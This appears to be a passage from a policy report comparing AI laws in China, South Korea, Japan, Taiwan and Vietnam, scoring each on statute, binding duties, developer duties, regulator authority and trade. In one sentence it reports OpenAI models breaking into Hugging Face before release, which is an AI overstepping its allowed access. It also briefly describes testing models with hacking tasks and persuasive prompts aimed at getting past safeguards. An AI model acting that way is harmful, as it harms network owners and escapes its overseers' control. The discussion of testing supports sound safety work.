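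The published product totals are good evidence that the CAC uses its powers, but weak evidence of how closely it checks the most capable models. They do not separate warnings from closures, or hobbyists' mini-programs from large developers' products, and a regulator can close thousands of small apps without examining a frontier model. For the same reason, comparing the number of products with the EU's record so far, which consists mostly of letters to companies, makes China look better than it should.

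### A general AI law

The State Council announced in 2023 that it would work toward an AI law, as DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023) recounts. Scholars have written drafts, the latest at Zhejiang University in October 2026, but the government has not published one.

Chinese officials have scheduled work on an AI law but no vote on one. The Standing Committee's plan for the year, NPCSC's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), lists 34 bills for review, none of them an AI law. It includes "healthy development of AI" only among projects that agencies should research and draft and that the committee may take up later. The State Council promised in its own plan to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). The National Development and Reform Commission,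 the state planning agency, repeated the promise in July and again on 3 November. The next day, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that China still had no unified national law specifically on AI. At its meeting on 6 November, the Standing Committee adopted laws on corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica, and ratified the agreement that establishes the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

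China's delay in passing a general AI law is partly deliberate. In Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences defends passing narrow rules first and a general law once regulators understand the technology and its uses. Zhi warns that a comprehensive law written too early could become a set of empty principles.

The legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in amendments that took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the article, the state supports AI research, computing infrastructure and training data, improves ethical norms, and strengthens risk monitoring and safety supervision. Zhi regards the new provisions as a solid legal basis for AI governance. They give ministries a stronger basis for future rules, but they are addressed to the state and place no duties on developers. The law also does not satisfy the statute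 test, because it is a cybersecurity law with one article on AI rather than a law specifically about AI.

Local legislatures have gone further. Shanghai and Shenzhen have had AI regulations since 2022, and in July 2026 Jiangsu province's legislature considered a draft that borrows from them. 新华日报's *词元”首次写入江苏省地方性法规* (2026) notes that the drafters had no national law directly on the subject to build on. Most of the Jiangsu draft concerns computing power, data, funding and support for companies, and a shorter part covers safety and ethics.

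These local regulations satisfy the statute test for only part of the country, so China gets a partial score. China would fail the test if the agency counted only national statutes.

### A model used only inside the company

If a Chinese laboratory trains its most capable model yet but uses it only to write code and help design the next model, the 2023 measures do not require it to assess the model, file it or report anything, because it offers nothing to the public. The measures also do not cover a company that serves only customers abroad. Latham & Watkins reads the 2026 rules on human-like services as also probably excluding internal use and research.

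The gap matters because a model can do harm before release, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. If the same thing happened at a Chinese laboratory, the Cybersecurity Law and the criminal code would cover the break-in, and separate rules in force since November 2025 require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents. But none of these would have required the laboratory to test the model for hacking ability before giving it access to a network.

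New ethics rules come closest to filling the gap. Latham & Watkins describe measures from March 2026 that require organisations to set up ethics committees and review AI work that may pose ethical risks. Certain high-risk projects that affect human behaviour, emotions or health also need a review by outside experts. These duties can apply during research, before any product exists. But organisations' own committees do most of the reviewing, and a coding model with dangerous hacking skills does not obviously belong in the high-risk category.

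The EU AI Act has a similar gap, since its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. It would therefore be unfair to mark China down only for exempting internal use. The larger difference is that the EU's duties apply to the model, while China's apply to the public service built on it, so a developer that only published a model for others to download and run might never trigger the Chinese assessment. That assessment is also narrower, covering mainly content, while the EU's rules cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

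IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI both released models on the scale of a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in the first half of 2026. Both companies run public chatbots, so the duty to assess risk applies to them. China gets a partial rating on the developer test because this duty is in force but covers only part of the subject.

### Judging a law by its form or by its effect

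An agency has some good reasons to ask for a statute. Other states would want some assurance that the rules they certified will survive a change of policy. Ministries can rewrite departmental rules without a legislative vote, and China's most important set still has "interim" in its title after three years.

The rules' legal rank also limits what they can do. A fine of 200,000 yuan is negligible for a company that spends billions on computing, although suspending its service would be a serious penalty. A more serious limit is that the rules need a basis in higher law, and the parent laws deal mostly with networks, data and personal information. A ministry that wanted to license the training of frontier models, as the IAIO plan proposes, might struggle to find a basis in any of them. Zhi, who otherwise defends the step-by-step approach, wants China to move filing, transparency and safety assessment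 into higher-ranking law in the next few years to give them more authority and make enforcement more effective.

One argument for judging China's AI rules by their effect is that companies have to follow them in practice. A provider that launches an unfiled chatbot in China can lose the service, and it matters little to the provider which body issued the rule. Another argument is speed. The CAC published its first draft of the generative AI measures in April 2023 and had the final version in force by August, while the EU has just postponed its high-risk rules to the end of 2027. Even the IAIO plan, which is flexible about legal mechanisms, seems to put enforceable standards ahead of the type of legal instrument.

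China's rules are the best argument against a test that considers only a rule's legal form. Shanghai's regulation raises China's score on the statute test because it comes from a legislature, even though it exists mainly to promote the AI industry. The 2023 measures can be used to take a product off the market, but they add nothing to the score. An agency that wanted to know whether China regulates AI would learn far more from the 2023 measures than from Shanghai's regulation.

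On balance, the case for judging rules by their effect is stronger, but legal form still matters. The agency could ask about the weaknesses that low legal rank causes: whether a ministry can repeal the rules at short notice, whether the penalties would deter a large developer, and whether the regulator has legal authority over models before release. China would do poorly on the third question and might do poorly on the first. A new statute would help China's case only if it fixed these weaknesses.

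### How China scores

| Test | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Partial | Local AI regulations only; no national AI law |
| Binding duty | Pass | Duties on AI providers, with penalties, in force since 2023 |
| Developer | Partial | Risk assessment for public services, mainly about content |
| Authority | Pass | The CAC can demand information, order corrections and suspend services |
| Trade | Fail | No restriction depends on an international agency's approval |

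China passes on authority because the CAC and its partner departments can enforce all the binding rules described here, although those rules are narrower than the EU's. The 19 EU states that got only a partial on authority lacked a confirmed regulator for some rules already in force.

China restricts trade in AI and may soon restrict it more. Buza and Taha report that in October 2026 the government consulted on adding 23 AI technologies to its export controls. Adopting the whole list would not by itself change China's score on the trade test.

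## South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea, unlike China, has a national statute specifically about AI that covers companies in every industry. The AI Basic Act and its implementing decree both took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Most of the Act's articles promote the AI industry, and a handful regulate AI in sensitive fields, AI-generated content and very large systems.

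### From 19 bills to one act

The government put an AI law on its agenda in 2019, and the Ministry of Science and ICT led the drafting. The fullest account is Park (2026), *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*. Park, a law professor, advised the ministry in 2021 not to copy the EU and sits on the presidential AI council, which now wants the Act amended. Park therefore criticizes the Act as a participant in the debate, but most of the legal details are easy to check against the text.

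South Korea's first attempt to pass an AI law failed over a clause that would have let companies launch AI first and left regulation for later. Civil society groups opposed the clause, the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting it, and the bill lapsed when the parliamentary term ended in 2024. The next National Assembly dropped the clause, merged 19 bills into one and passed it on 26 December 2024. Both main parties supported it, according to IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, despite the political crisis that followed the president's failed attempt to impose martial law. The chair of the judiciary committee accepted that parts of the bill might be unfinished and proposed passing it anyway and fixing them by amendment.

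Doubts about the Act grew during 2025, and one member proposed a three-year delay. The proposal failed in committee, so the ministry softened the Act through its decree and guidelines. It issued the decree on 21 January 2026, one day before companies had to comply.

The EU's duties on developers of the largest AI systems have applied since August 2025. This makes it hard to accept officials' claim, reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026), that South Korea's safety duties for such systems are a world first.

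### High-impact AI

The Act defines high-impact AI as systems that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and that operate in a listed field. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, lists ten fields, including drinking water, nuclear facilities, medical devices, transport, hiring, loans, school assessment and the use of biometric data in criminal investigations. The government can add more fields by decree.

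A company that supplies AI must check whether its product is high-impact, and can ask the ministry to decide. If it is, the company must have plans for managing risk, explaining the system's results, and protecting users, along with human oversight and records of what it has done. It must also "endeavor" to assess the effect on fundamental rights, but faces no order or fine if it doesn't.

These duties resemble the EU's postponed high-risk rules and are already in force, but in practice they apply to very little. The ministry's guideline limits the category largely to fully automated uses, and the ministry has acknowledged that few systems qualify today apart from highly automated self-driving cars. The decree exempts self-driving cars from some or all of the duties if they comply with transport law, so even they may have few duties under the Act.

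The guideline also changes who gets protection. Suppose a developer sells recruitment software to an employer, which uses it to reject an applicant. Under the EU AI Act, both the developer and the employer have duties, and the law protects the applicant. Under the Korean guideline, the employer is a "user", so the developer owes its duties mainly to the employer, and the employer has none. Park thinks a court could reject this reading, since guidelines do not bind judges. But until a court does, an agency that read only the statute would overestimate how much regulation South Korean companies face.

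### Labels

The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* defines generative AI as systems that create text, sound, images, video or other output by imitating the structure and characteristics of the input data. Companies must tell users in advance that a product uses generative or high-impact AI and label what generative AI produces.

Under the decree and guideline, the labelling duty depends on where people see the content. Inside a chatbot or image tool, a logo or a line of text on the screen is enough. If users can download or share the content, the company must mark the file itself, either with a mark people can perceive or with a machine-readable mark and at least one visible or audible notice. Realistic fake images, video and voices always need a mark people can perceive, although artists may place it where it does not spoil the work.

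The Act places these duties on companies, so a person who uses a tool to make a deepfake and then posts it does not have to label it. Park considers this the largest gap in the labelling rules.

### Systems above the training compute threshold

Article 32 covers what Korean officials call high-performance AI. The decree sets the training compute threshold at 10^26 floating-point operations, partly because American rules use the same number. That is ten times the EU's figure. A system must also use state-of-the-art technology and pose risks that could have a broad and significant effect on life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

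Park found in March 2026 that no Korean model had reached the threshold. A few American models probably had. The research group Epoch AI, which Park cites, estimated 5 × 10^26 operations for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. These are outside estimates, and a model must also meet the other two conditions. GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, may no longer count as state of the art. The leading models released since March have probably crossed the threshold too, but developers rarely publish the figure.

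For now, then, the duties concern foreign companies almost exclusively. The Act deals with this by requiring some foreign suppliers to appoint a representative in South Korea, who answers to the government on their behalf. A company needs one if it meets any of these conditions:

- total turnover of at least 1 trillion won (about $670 million) in the previous year
- turnover from AI of at least 10 billion won (about $6.7 million) in the previous year
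- an average of at least a million users in South Korea during the last three months of the previous year
- an earlier fine under the Act

The largest American developers easily meet the first condition.

### Managing risk and testing a model

Article 32 seems to conflict with Schwab and colleagues' finding that no jurisdiction they mapped outside the EU requires developers to evaluate their models. Under the article, the company must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, set up a risk management system that monitors and responds to safety accidents, and submit the results to the minister.

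The mapping by Schwab and colleagues lists risk assessment and model evaluation under separate headings, and keeping them separate resolves the conflict. A company that has to manage risk must work out what could go wrong, judge how likely and how serious it would be, and take precautions. It can do much of this without testing the system, using what its engineers already believe about it. To evaluate a model, a company must run it and record what it does, which may show that the engineers were wrong. For example, it could give the model hacking tasks on a closed network or try to get past its safeguards with persuasive prompts.

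A developer could satisfy the wording of Article 32 without noticing that its new model can break into company networks. Its filing in Seoul could list cyberattack as a moderate risk, describe a filter that blocks suspicious requests, and name the team that will respond to accidents. The tests that the EU AI Act requires would have a fair chance of revealing what the model can do.

The Korean duty could become stricter without a change in the statute. A frontier model is hard to assess properly without testing, so the ministry might reject a filing without test results. The minister also sets the detailed methods by public notice, which could require tests. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft of this notice, which covers how to identify, assess and mitigate risks and sets reporting deadlines, including one of seven days after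 a serious incident. The draft alone does not show that South Korea has a binding duty to report incidents. The ministry's separate safety guideline is more detailed, but Park finds its obligations broad and ambiguous.

South Korea still satisfies the developer test, because the statute itself imposes a duty to assess risk and any one of the three duties is enough. An agency that required testing would have to reject South Korea.

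Article 32 also does not seem to apply while a company uses a model only internally, because the Act defines an AI developer as someone who develops AI and provides it. Once the company offers the model to others, its assessment must cover the system's whole life, including the period before release.

### Orders, fines and the grace period

The minister can carry out fact-finding inspections and order a company to stop or correct a breach, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. The Act also provides for an AI Safety Institute, but the ministry holds the power to give orders.

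The highest fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is less than the maximum under China's companion-app rules and far less than the EU's. Article 43 allows fines for only three things: failing to tell users in advance about high-impact or generative AI, failing to appoint a domestic representative, and disobeying an order from the minister. The ministry therefore cannot fine a developer for never assessing its risks unless it first orders the developer to comply and the developer ignores the order. A suspension order could cost a large company far more than any fine, but only a company that obeyed the order would bear that cost.

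The ministry is not yet imposing these fines. It announced a one-year grace period, which should end around 22 January 2027. The grace period covers investigations as well as fines, except in serious cases such as deaths or human rights abuses. It is ministry policy and is not in the Act, so the ministry could presumably shorten or extend it without the legislature's approval.

No fine under the Act is known so far. 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, reports that Amazon Web Services (AWS) regards the Korean approach, which offers guidance rather than punishment in the first year, as a reference for other countries. AWS sells AI services in South Korea, so its approval of light enforcement is unsurprising.

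By late September, the ministry's support desk had received 461 online questions, 212 of them about transparency, according to 조's *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (2026). Businesses were still unsure how to label AI output and which systems counted as high-impact. The ministry is rewriting its high-impact AI guidelines and hopes to finish in January 2027, or by mid-2027 at the latest, according to 서울신문's *[단독] “AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). The grace period could therefore run out before companies know which products the duties cover.

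### Amendments in 2026

The legislature amended the Act on 30 December 2025, before it took effect. Almost all of the changes promote AI. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) lists preference for AI products in public procurement, help with the cost of AI services for people who have trouble accessing them, and support for research institutes. Part of the amendment applied from 22 January and the rest from 21 July, as the business daily Edaily confirmed that day. In October the news agency Newspim reported that the legislature had passed another amendment, which requires AI training data built with public money to go into a shared national collection.

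Members of the National Assembly also introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). Some would tighten the rules. One would let the state designate and manage models that pose a grave risk to national security or public safety, and another would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do. Others would loosen the rules, for instance by dropping the labelling requirement for pictures in which AI has only corrected the colours. In September a government working group also began drafting articles for a wider reform, ZDNet Korea reported. The bill on grave-risk models would bring South Korea closer to the IAIO's idea of state control over frontier models, but the scoring rule gives no points for bills.

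### South Korea's scores

| Test | Score | Reason | Effect of the grace period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Pass | National act on AI, in force since January 2026 | None |
| Binding duty | Pass | Duties on AI suppliers, backed by orders and fines | Fines suspended by policy, not by law |
| Developer | Pass | Duty to assess and mitigate risk above 10^26 operations | None: the duty already applies |
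| Authority | Pass | The ministry can inspect companies and order changes | Fewer investigations, same legal powers |
| Trade | Fail | No restriction depends on an international agency's approval | None |

The Act clearly sets no import or export limits. None appear in the article list published by KLRI (2026), the institute that translates Korean statutes, and the article on international matters supports Korean companies expanding abroad. Ordinary export controls in other Korean laws would not change the trade score.

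The binding-duty score is the most open to dispute. A company that breaks the Act today will almost certainly not be fined, so someone could reasonably argue for a partial score until late January 2027. South Korea passes because the duties and penalties are both legally in force, and the ministry has only chosen not to use the penalties for a time. If the National Assembly had written the delay into the Act, the penalties would not yet apply and the score would be partial. EU member states pass on the same basis, although the Commission has not yet fined a model developer. An agency that judged countries by results, as the IAIO would, could not credit South Korea for enforcement until the ministry began enforcing the Act.

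## Japan's AI Promotion Act and Taiwan's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI law contains fines that the government is not yet using. Japan and Taiwan also have national AI laws, but neither law contains fines for companies. Both are framework laws, which set principles and give the government tasks, such as writing a plan or setting up a committee, but place few or no duties on companies. If an agency required only that a country have an AI law, both laws would qualify.

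### What Japan's Act requires

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and the act has been fully in force since 1 September 2025. It created an AI Strategic Headquarters in the Cabinet. The prime minister chairs the headquarters, and every other minister is a member. The headquarters drafts a national AI basic plan for the Cabinet to approve. Godsoe and Terada, in *Japan's AI governance*, report that it first met in September 2025 and approved a plan in December. The plan includes 1 trillion yen (about $6.3 billion) of public investment over five years.

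Article 7 sets out duties for anyone who develops or supplies AI products or uses AI in a business. They are to "endeavor" to use AI to become more efficient and "must cooperate" with government measures, according to the official translation, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025). However, the Act does not define cooperation and sets no penalty for refusing it.

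Article 16 is the government's main tool for dealing with individual companies. Officials collect information about AI and analyse cases where its misuse has infringed people's rights. They can then give companies guidance, advice or information, or take "other necessary measures". The article does not let them demand documents, enter premises or order a company to change a product. Under Article 25, the headquarters can ask a company for help when it finds this "particularly necessary", but the company can decline.

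Guidelines supply most of the detail. The headquarters issued general guidelines in December 2025, and two ministries publish longer guidance for AI developers, suppliers and business users. In draft rules on intellectual property, Japan urges companies to disclose how they collect training data, but these rules are also not legally binding, according to Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement*.

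### Why Japan left out penalties

In early 2024 the Japanese government signalled a preference for strong regulation, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Japan’s AI Promotion Act*. But an expert panel, which held seven meetings from July 2024, recommended combining existing laws with guidelines to promote innovation while dealing with risks. The panel's summary, *AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 中間とりまとめ 概要*, notes that many people were anxious about AI. This anxiety was a reason to pass a law. The summary also notes that Japan had fallen behind other countries in developing and using AI, and the fear of falling further behind was a reason to keep the law light.

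Godsoe and Terada, who practise law in Tokyo, give another reason. Japan's binding laws on personal data, copyright, product liability and competition already apply to AI, so the government can reserve hard penalties for areas where the law is settled and watch how AI develops before it writes new rules.

The weakness of this argument is that existing laws mostly cover the use of AI. At a government working group in October 2026, one member pointed out that laws on particular industries do not regulate the stage at which companies develop and experiment with models, according to *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026), an article on the news site 日本時事新聞. A risk assessment of a frontier model would do the most good at that stage.

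### Investigations and a planned amendment

The government has used its power to investigate, and some companies did not cooperate. The Cabinet Office working group reviewing the Act acknowledged this in an outline of its conclusions on 18 November 2026. *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026), from the same news site, notes that the outline does not identify the companies or the investigations. It is therefore unclear whether the refusals concerned a minor survey or a serious incident.

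Members had already said in October that voluntary information-gathering worked in some areas and not in others. One also questioned whether Article 16 lets officials ask for a report when harm is likely but has not happened, because the article refers to cases where someone's rights have already been infringed.

On 27 November a government panel outlined a bill to amend the Act. According to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026), the bill would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks and AI operators to report serious incidents. The government could issue orders and punish companies that disobeyed them. The working group also wants to apply the duties to foreign services that people in Japan use to a certain extent, and to exempt AI whose specifications make it low-risk.

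The working group still considers it wrong to regulate AI development and use as such. It therefore recommends only "indirect" penalties, as 日本時事新聞 explains. A company that neglected safety would face punishment only for then ignoring the government's request for a report or its instructions to fix the problem.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* that the proposed maximum penalties are a fine of 100 million yen (about $628,000) and a year in prison. The fine would be about 30 times South Korea's maximum. These figures need confirmation because the working group's outline set no amounts.

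The government has not yet submitted the bill to the Diet, so Japan gets no points for it. If the Diet enacted it in this form, Japan would probably pass the binding-duty, developer and authority tests as soon as the new rules applied.

### Whether a law without penalties should count

Japanese ministries have long steered industries through "administrative guidance", which is not legally binding. Companies usually follow it because they will need the same ministry's goodwill for permits, contracts or subsidies. Article 16 does not mention naming companies publicly, but "other necessary measures" seems broad enough to allow it. Public naming would add pressure on companies that depend on their reputation with Japanese customers and banks.

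Godsoe and Terada argue that the guidelines, though not binding, are "not optional". Courts may come to treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care, so a company that ignored the guidelines could find it harder to defend against a claim for damages. Government buyers also use a checklist that rates AI suppliers on risk management and data handling. On this view, a foreign inspector who looked only for fines would underestimate how much Japanese companies do to follow the guidelines.

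This argument is plausible for a Japanese bank or electronics maker. It is weaker for the companies that an international AI agency would care about most, because American and Chinese developers build most of the leading models. A developer in California may have few Japanese permits to lose. Members of the working group also worried that if Japan could not enforce its rules abroad, domestic companies would carry most of the burden.

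An agency would also struggle to verify informal pressure. Inspectors can read a statute, count a regulator's orders and check whether companies obeyed them, but they cannot easily measure how much a company fears a ministry's displeasure or predict whether the next government will use that influence. Other member states would be giving up trade or accepting costly rules in return for Japan's promise, so they would want a firmer commitment than custom provides.

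Japan's own experience is the best evidence against relying on advice. The government tried the soft approach it had designed, found that some companies would not answer its questions, and is now preparing a bill with orders and penalties. Anthropic, one of the companies the bill would regulate, told the working group through its Japanese subsidiary in November that developers' own efforts were insufficient, and it supported clear rules for frontier developers. Google was more cautious and asked the government not to impose duties that apply before release.

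Japan's Act should therefore count as an AI law, but an agency should not treat it as proof that Japan can regulate AI companies. Under the Act, Japanese officials can only advise a chatbot's owner, while Chinese officials can shut the chatbot down, even though Japan fully passes the statute test and China passes only partially.

### Taiwan's principles and deadlines

Taiwan's AI Basic Act took effect on 14 January 2026, the day the president promulgated it. That date comes from the official gazette of Taiwan's Presidential Office (總統府, 2026), which gives the year as 115 in Taiwan's own calendar. The marketing news site PPC Land dates the promulgation to 8 January 2025, which is clearly wrong because its own timeline has the cabinet sending the draft to the legislature in August 2025.

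The Act has 20 articles and sets seven principles for AI:

- sustainable development and well-being
- human autonomy
- privacy protection and data governance
- security and safety
- transparency and explainability
- fairness and non-discrimination
- accountability

Most of the other articles give tasks to public bodies. The National Science and Technology Council is the lead authority, and each ministry handles AI in its own field. The Ministry of Digital Affairs develops a system for classifying AI risks and provides or recommends tools for testing AI. A national strategy committee under the premier coordinates the work and adopts national guidelines for AI development. It must meet at least once a year. The cabinet announced in May 2026 that it would set up the committee (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan to establish national AI strategy committee*, 2026), and the council is drafting the guidelines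 (Taipei Times, 2026).

When the Act passed, this division of work raised doubts about whether the council or the digital ministry should manage the detailed rules, as Chuang and Kuo reported in *Taiwan's AI Basic Act passed, but poses further questions about AI regulations*.

Under Article 18, the government has two years, until January 2028, to pass, amend or repeal the rules needed to bring its laws into line with the Act. Where existing rules leave a gap before then, the relevant ministry interprets and applies the law in consultation with the council. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the digital ministry has issued version 1.0 of its risk classification, which other authorities are to use when they write their own rules.

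Li and Hsiung conclude in *AI Watch* that the Act imposes no obligations on the private sector, although one sentence in Article 5 requires clear warnings on AI products that the authorities have classified as high-risk. That sentence does not specify who must add the warning, and the Act contains no penalty for leaving it out, so a ministry would need to write a further rule before it could punish a supplier.

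Article 11 may also affect how strict those further rules are. If the rules on AI conflict with other regulations, officials must prioritize promoting new technology and services, as long as they respect the seven principles.

### A law without a seat at the UN

An agency might be unable to admit Taiwan even if it found Taiwan's AI law acceptable. Taiwan has its own government, legislature and courts, but China claims it as part of its territory. In 1971 the UN General Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing, and only about a dozen states have diplomatic relations with Taipei. If the agency's charter admitted only states, or only UN members, Taiwan almost certainly couldn't join, however strict its AI law became. Norway, by contrast, is undisputedly a state but may still lack an AI law.

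Taiwan's exclusion would be a practical problem for the agency because factories there make most of the world's most advanced chips, including many that train frontier models. The IAIO plan's chip controls would have gaps if the largest manufacturer took no part in them.

The plan would ban AI products with uncertified countries in their supply chains. If Taiwan could not obtain certification and the agency counted chips as part of the supply chain, members would have to ban most leading AI models, including their own. To avoid this, the agency would need to certify Taiwan or write an exception for it.

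Several organisations include Taiwan without settling whether it is a state. The World Trade Organization admits any "separate customs territory" that controls its own trade relations, and Taiwan joined on that basis in January 2002, a few weeks after China. The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum calls its members "economies", and Taiwan takes part as "Chinese Taipei". Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, also lists the AI Basic Act under "Chinese Taipei".

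Two bodies that inspired the IAIO plan or similar proposals, the FATF and the IAEA, have also worked with Taiwan. Taiwan belongs to a regional partner of the FATF, the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering, which has assessed it against the FATF's standards. The IAEA has inspected nuclear material in Taiwan for decades under an agreement that also involves the United States, although Taiwan lost its place in the agency in the early 1970s.

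Certification without membership would probably be the easiest of these arrangements to copy. Inspectors could examine Taiwan's regulator and publish a result without recognising Taiwan as a state, but Taiwan would have to follow standards it had no vote on. Membership as a separate territory, as in the WTO, would give it a vote, but the founders would have to write that into the charter at the start. China accepted such wording for the WTO when it was itself seeking to join. It might refuse for an AI agency, and without China the agency would lack one of the two leading AI powers.

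None of this would help Taiwan with the content of its law. The IAIO would still find no enforceable duties to certify.

### How Japan and Taiwan score

Taiwan's scores stand apart from the count of UN members.

| Test | Japan | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Pass | Pass |
| Binding duty | Fail: duty to cooperate, but no penalty | Fail: no enforceable duties on companies |
| Developer | Fail: voluntary guidelines only | Fail: no duties on model developers |
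| Authority | Fail: officials can ask and advise, but not order | Fail: no such powers in the Act |
| Trade | Fail | Fail |

The binding-duty score would change if general laws counted. Japan's product liability and data protection laws bind AI companies, but they apply to every industry. Most countries have similar laws, so almost every state would pass if these were enough. A planned Japanese rule that is specific to AI will require election campaigns to label AI-generated images and videos from March 2027, according to Berita Harian's *Jepun wajibkan kandungan AI dalam kempen pilihan raya dilabel mulai Mac* (2026). But it regulates campaign material, not the companies that develop or supply AI.

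Japan restricts exports of chip-making equipment, and in June 2025 Taiwan added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to its export control list. Neither government bases these controls on an international agency's approval, so both fail the trade test.

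## Vietnam, Kazakhstan, Russia and other states with recent AI statutes

Vietnam and Kazakhstan brought AI statutes into force in early 2026 that put binding duties on companies, although both countries want AI industries and neither has a company near the frontier. Japan, by contrast, kept its AI law light partly because it feared falling further behind. Russia's law, which followed in September, deals mainly with which Russian models qualify for state support and imposes very little on other developers.

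### Vietnam's risk classes

Vietnam's National Assembly passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. It replaced the AI chapter of a law on the digital technology industry, which had been in force for two months. The new law covers Vietnamese and foreign companies that develop, supply or use AI in Vietnam, but not AI used solely for defence, security or encryption.

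*Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (VGP, 2026), the government's English translation, divides AI systems into three risk classes. A high-risk system could significantly harm people's lives, health or rights, public interests, or national security. A medium-risk system could confuse or manipulate people who do not realise they are dealing with AI. All other systems are low-risk.

In Vietnam, suppliers classify their own systems before launch. An ordinary chatbot would usually be medium-risk. Its supplier has to document the classification, notify the Ministry of Science and Technology through an online portal, make sure users know they are talking to a machine, and put machine-readable marks in any images, audio or video the chatbot generates. The supplier can then launch the chatbot, whereas in China it would have to wait for the regulator's approval.

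High-risk systems need a conformity assessment before use. An outside body must certify some of them, and suppliers may assess the rest themselves. Suppliers must also manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical records and let humans intervene. If a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone followed the rules, the organisation using it compensates the victim and can try to recover the money from the supplier or developer.

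For several months, companies could not be sure which AI systems were high-risk under Vietnam's rules. Decree 142, the first set of detailed rules, took effect on 1 May, but the prime minister's list of high-risk systems was still pending in June, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026). The government published the list in July. It contains 46 systems and has applied since 15 August, according to Morrison Foerster.

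The law also prohibits certain acts regardless of the system's risk class. These include using AI to exploit children, elderly people or other vulnerable groups, using it to deceive people systematically with imitations of real people or events if this causes serious harm, and disabling human oversight. Another clause bans falsified content that could seriously harm national security, public order or "social safety". Officials could apply this clause to satirical deepfakes as well as dangerous ones. The law firm Baker McKenzie considers the prohibitions intentionally broad and expects them to give local authorities extensive enforcement powers.

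Systems already in operation on 1 March 2026 have until 1 March 2027 to comply with Vietnam's AI law, or until 1 September 2027 if they are used in health care, education or finance. The authorities can suspend a system before then if it risks serious harm. Vietnam is stricter on older systems than the EU, which may never apply its high-risk rules to some older products.

### Vietnam's regulator and its missing fines

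The ministry has strong powers on paper. During an inspection, companies must hand over technical files, system logs and training data. Officials can demand a new classification if a supplier has misdescribed its system, and they can suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. But when suppliers explain how their systems work, they do not have to reveal source code, detailed algorithms or parameters, whereas EU market surveillance authorities can demand source code.

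The portal that receives companies' notifications and incident reports opened on 28 August, according to the government's online newspaper (Báo Điện tử Chính phủ, *Cổng thông tin một cửa về trí tuệ nhân tạo*, 2026). Vietnam passes the authority test because these powers are in force and the ministry is operating.

Vietnam's AI law is weakest on penalties, because it makes violators liable to administrative sanctions or prosecution but leaves the details of the sanctions to a government decree. MLex's *Vietnam passes first AI law, removes revenue-based penalties* reports that legislators removed fines based on a company's revenue before the vote. No decree setting fines under the law is known.

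The recent Decree 401 does not clearly fill the gap, because it enforces the older law on the digital technology industry, from which the AI law removed the AI chapter. It sets fines of up to 200 million dong (less than $8,000) for organisations that break the industry rules. Many of these fines protect the industry or the state's subsidies. According to Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Amendes jusqu’à 200 millions de dôngs dans le secteur des technologies numériques* (2026), the top fines cover fraud by companies seeking incentives for large AI data centres. The decree also punishes the use of digital products for prohibited acts, unless a more specialised law applies.

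Even its starting date is in doubt, since Le Courrier du Vietnam gives 22 November and Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Decree 401* (2026) gives 22 December. Vietnam gets a partial on the binding-duty test under either date, because companies already have duties but the fines for breaching them still require a decree.

### Vietnam and frontier developers

Vietnam's AI law mentions general-purpose models only as something the state should develop. It sets no training compute threshold and has no chapter on the largest models. Baker McKenzie finds that developers have few duties beyond responding to incidents.

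That is still enough to pass the developer test. When a serious incident occurs, developers and suppliers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Anyone who trains a model counts as a developer, and serious incidents include events that only risk significant harm, for example to cybersecurity. Decree 142 gives companies more time to report than an earlier draft did, according to MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026).

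This would be of little use to an agency that wants to prevent harm, because a frontier developer can launch a general-purpose chatbot in Vietnam without testing whether it can help someone attack a power grid. The developer has to contact the ministry about that danger only after something has gone wrong.

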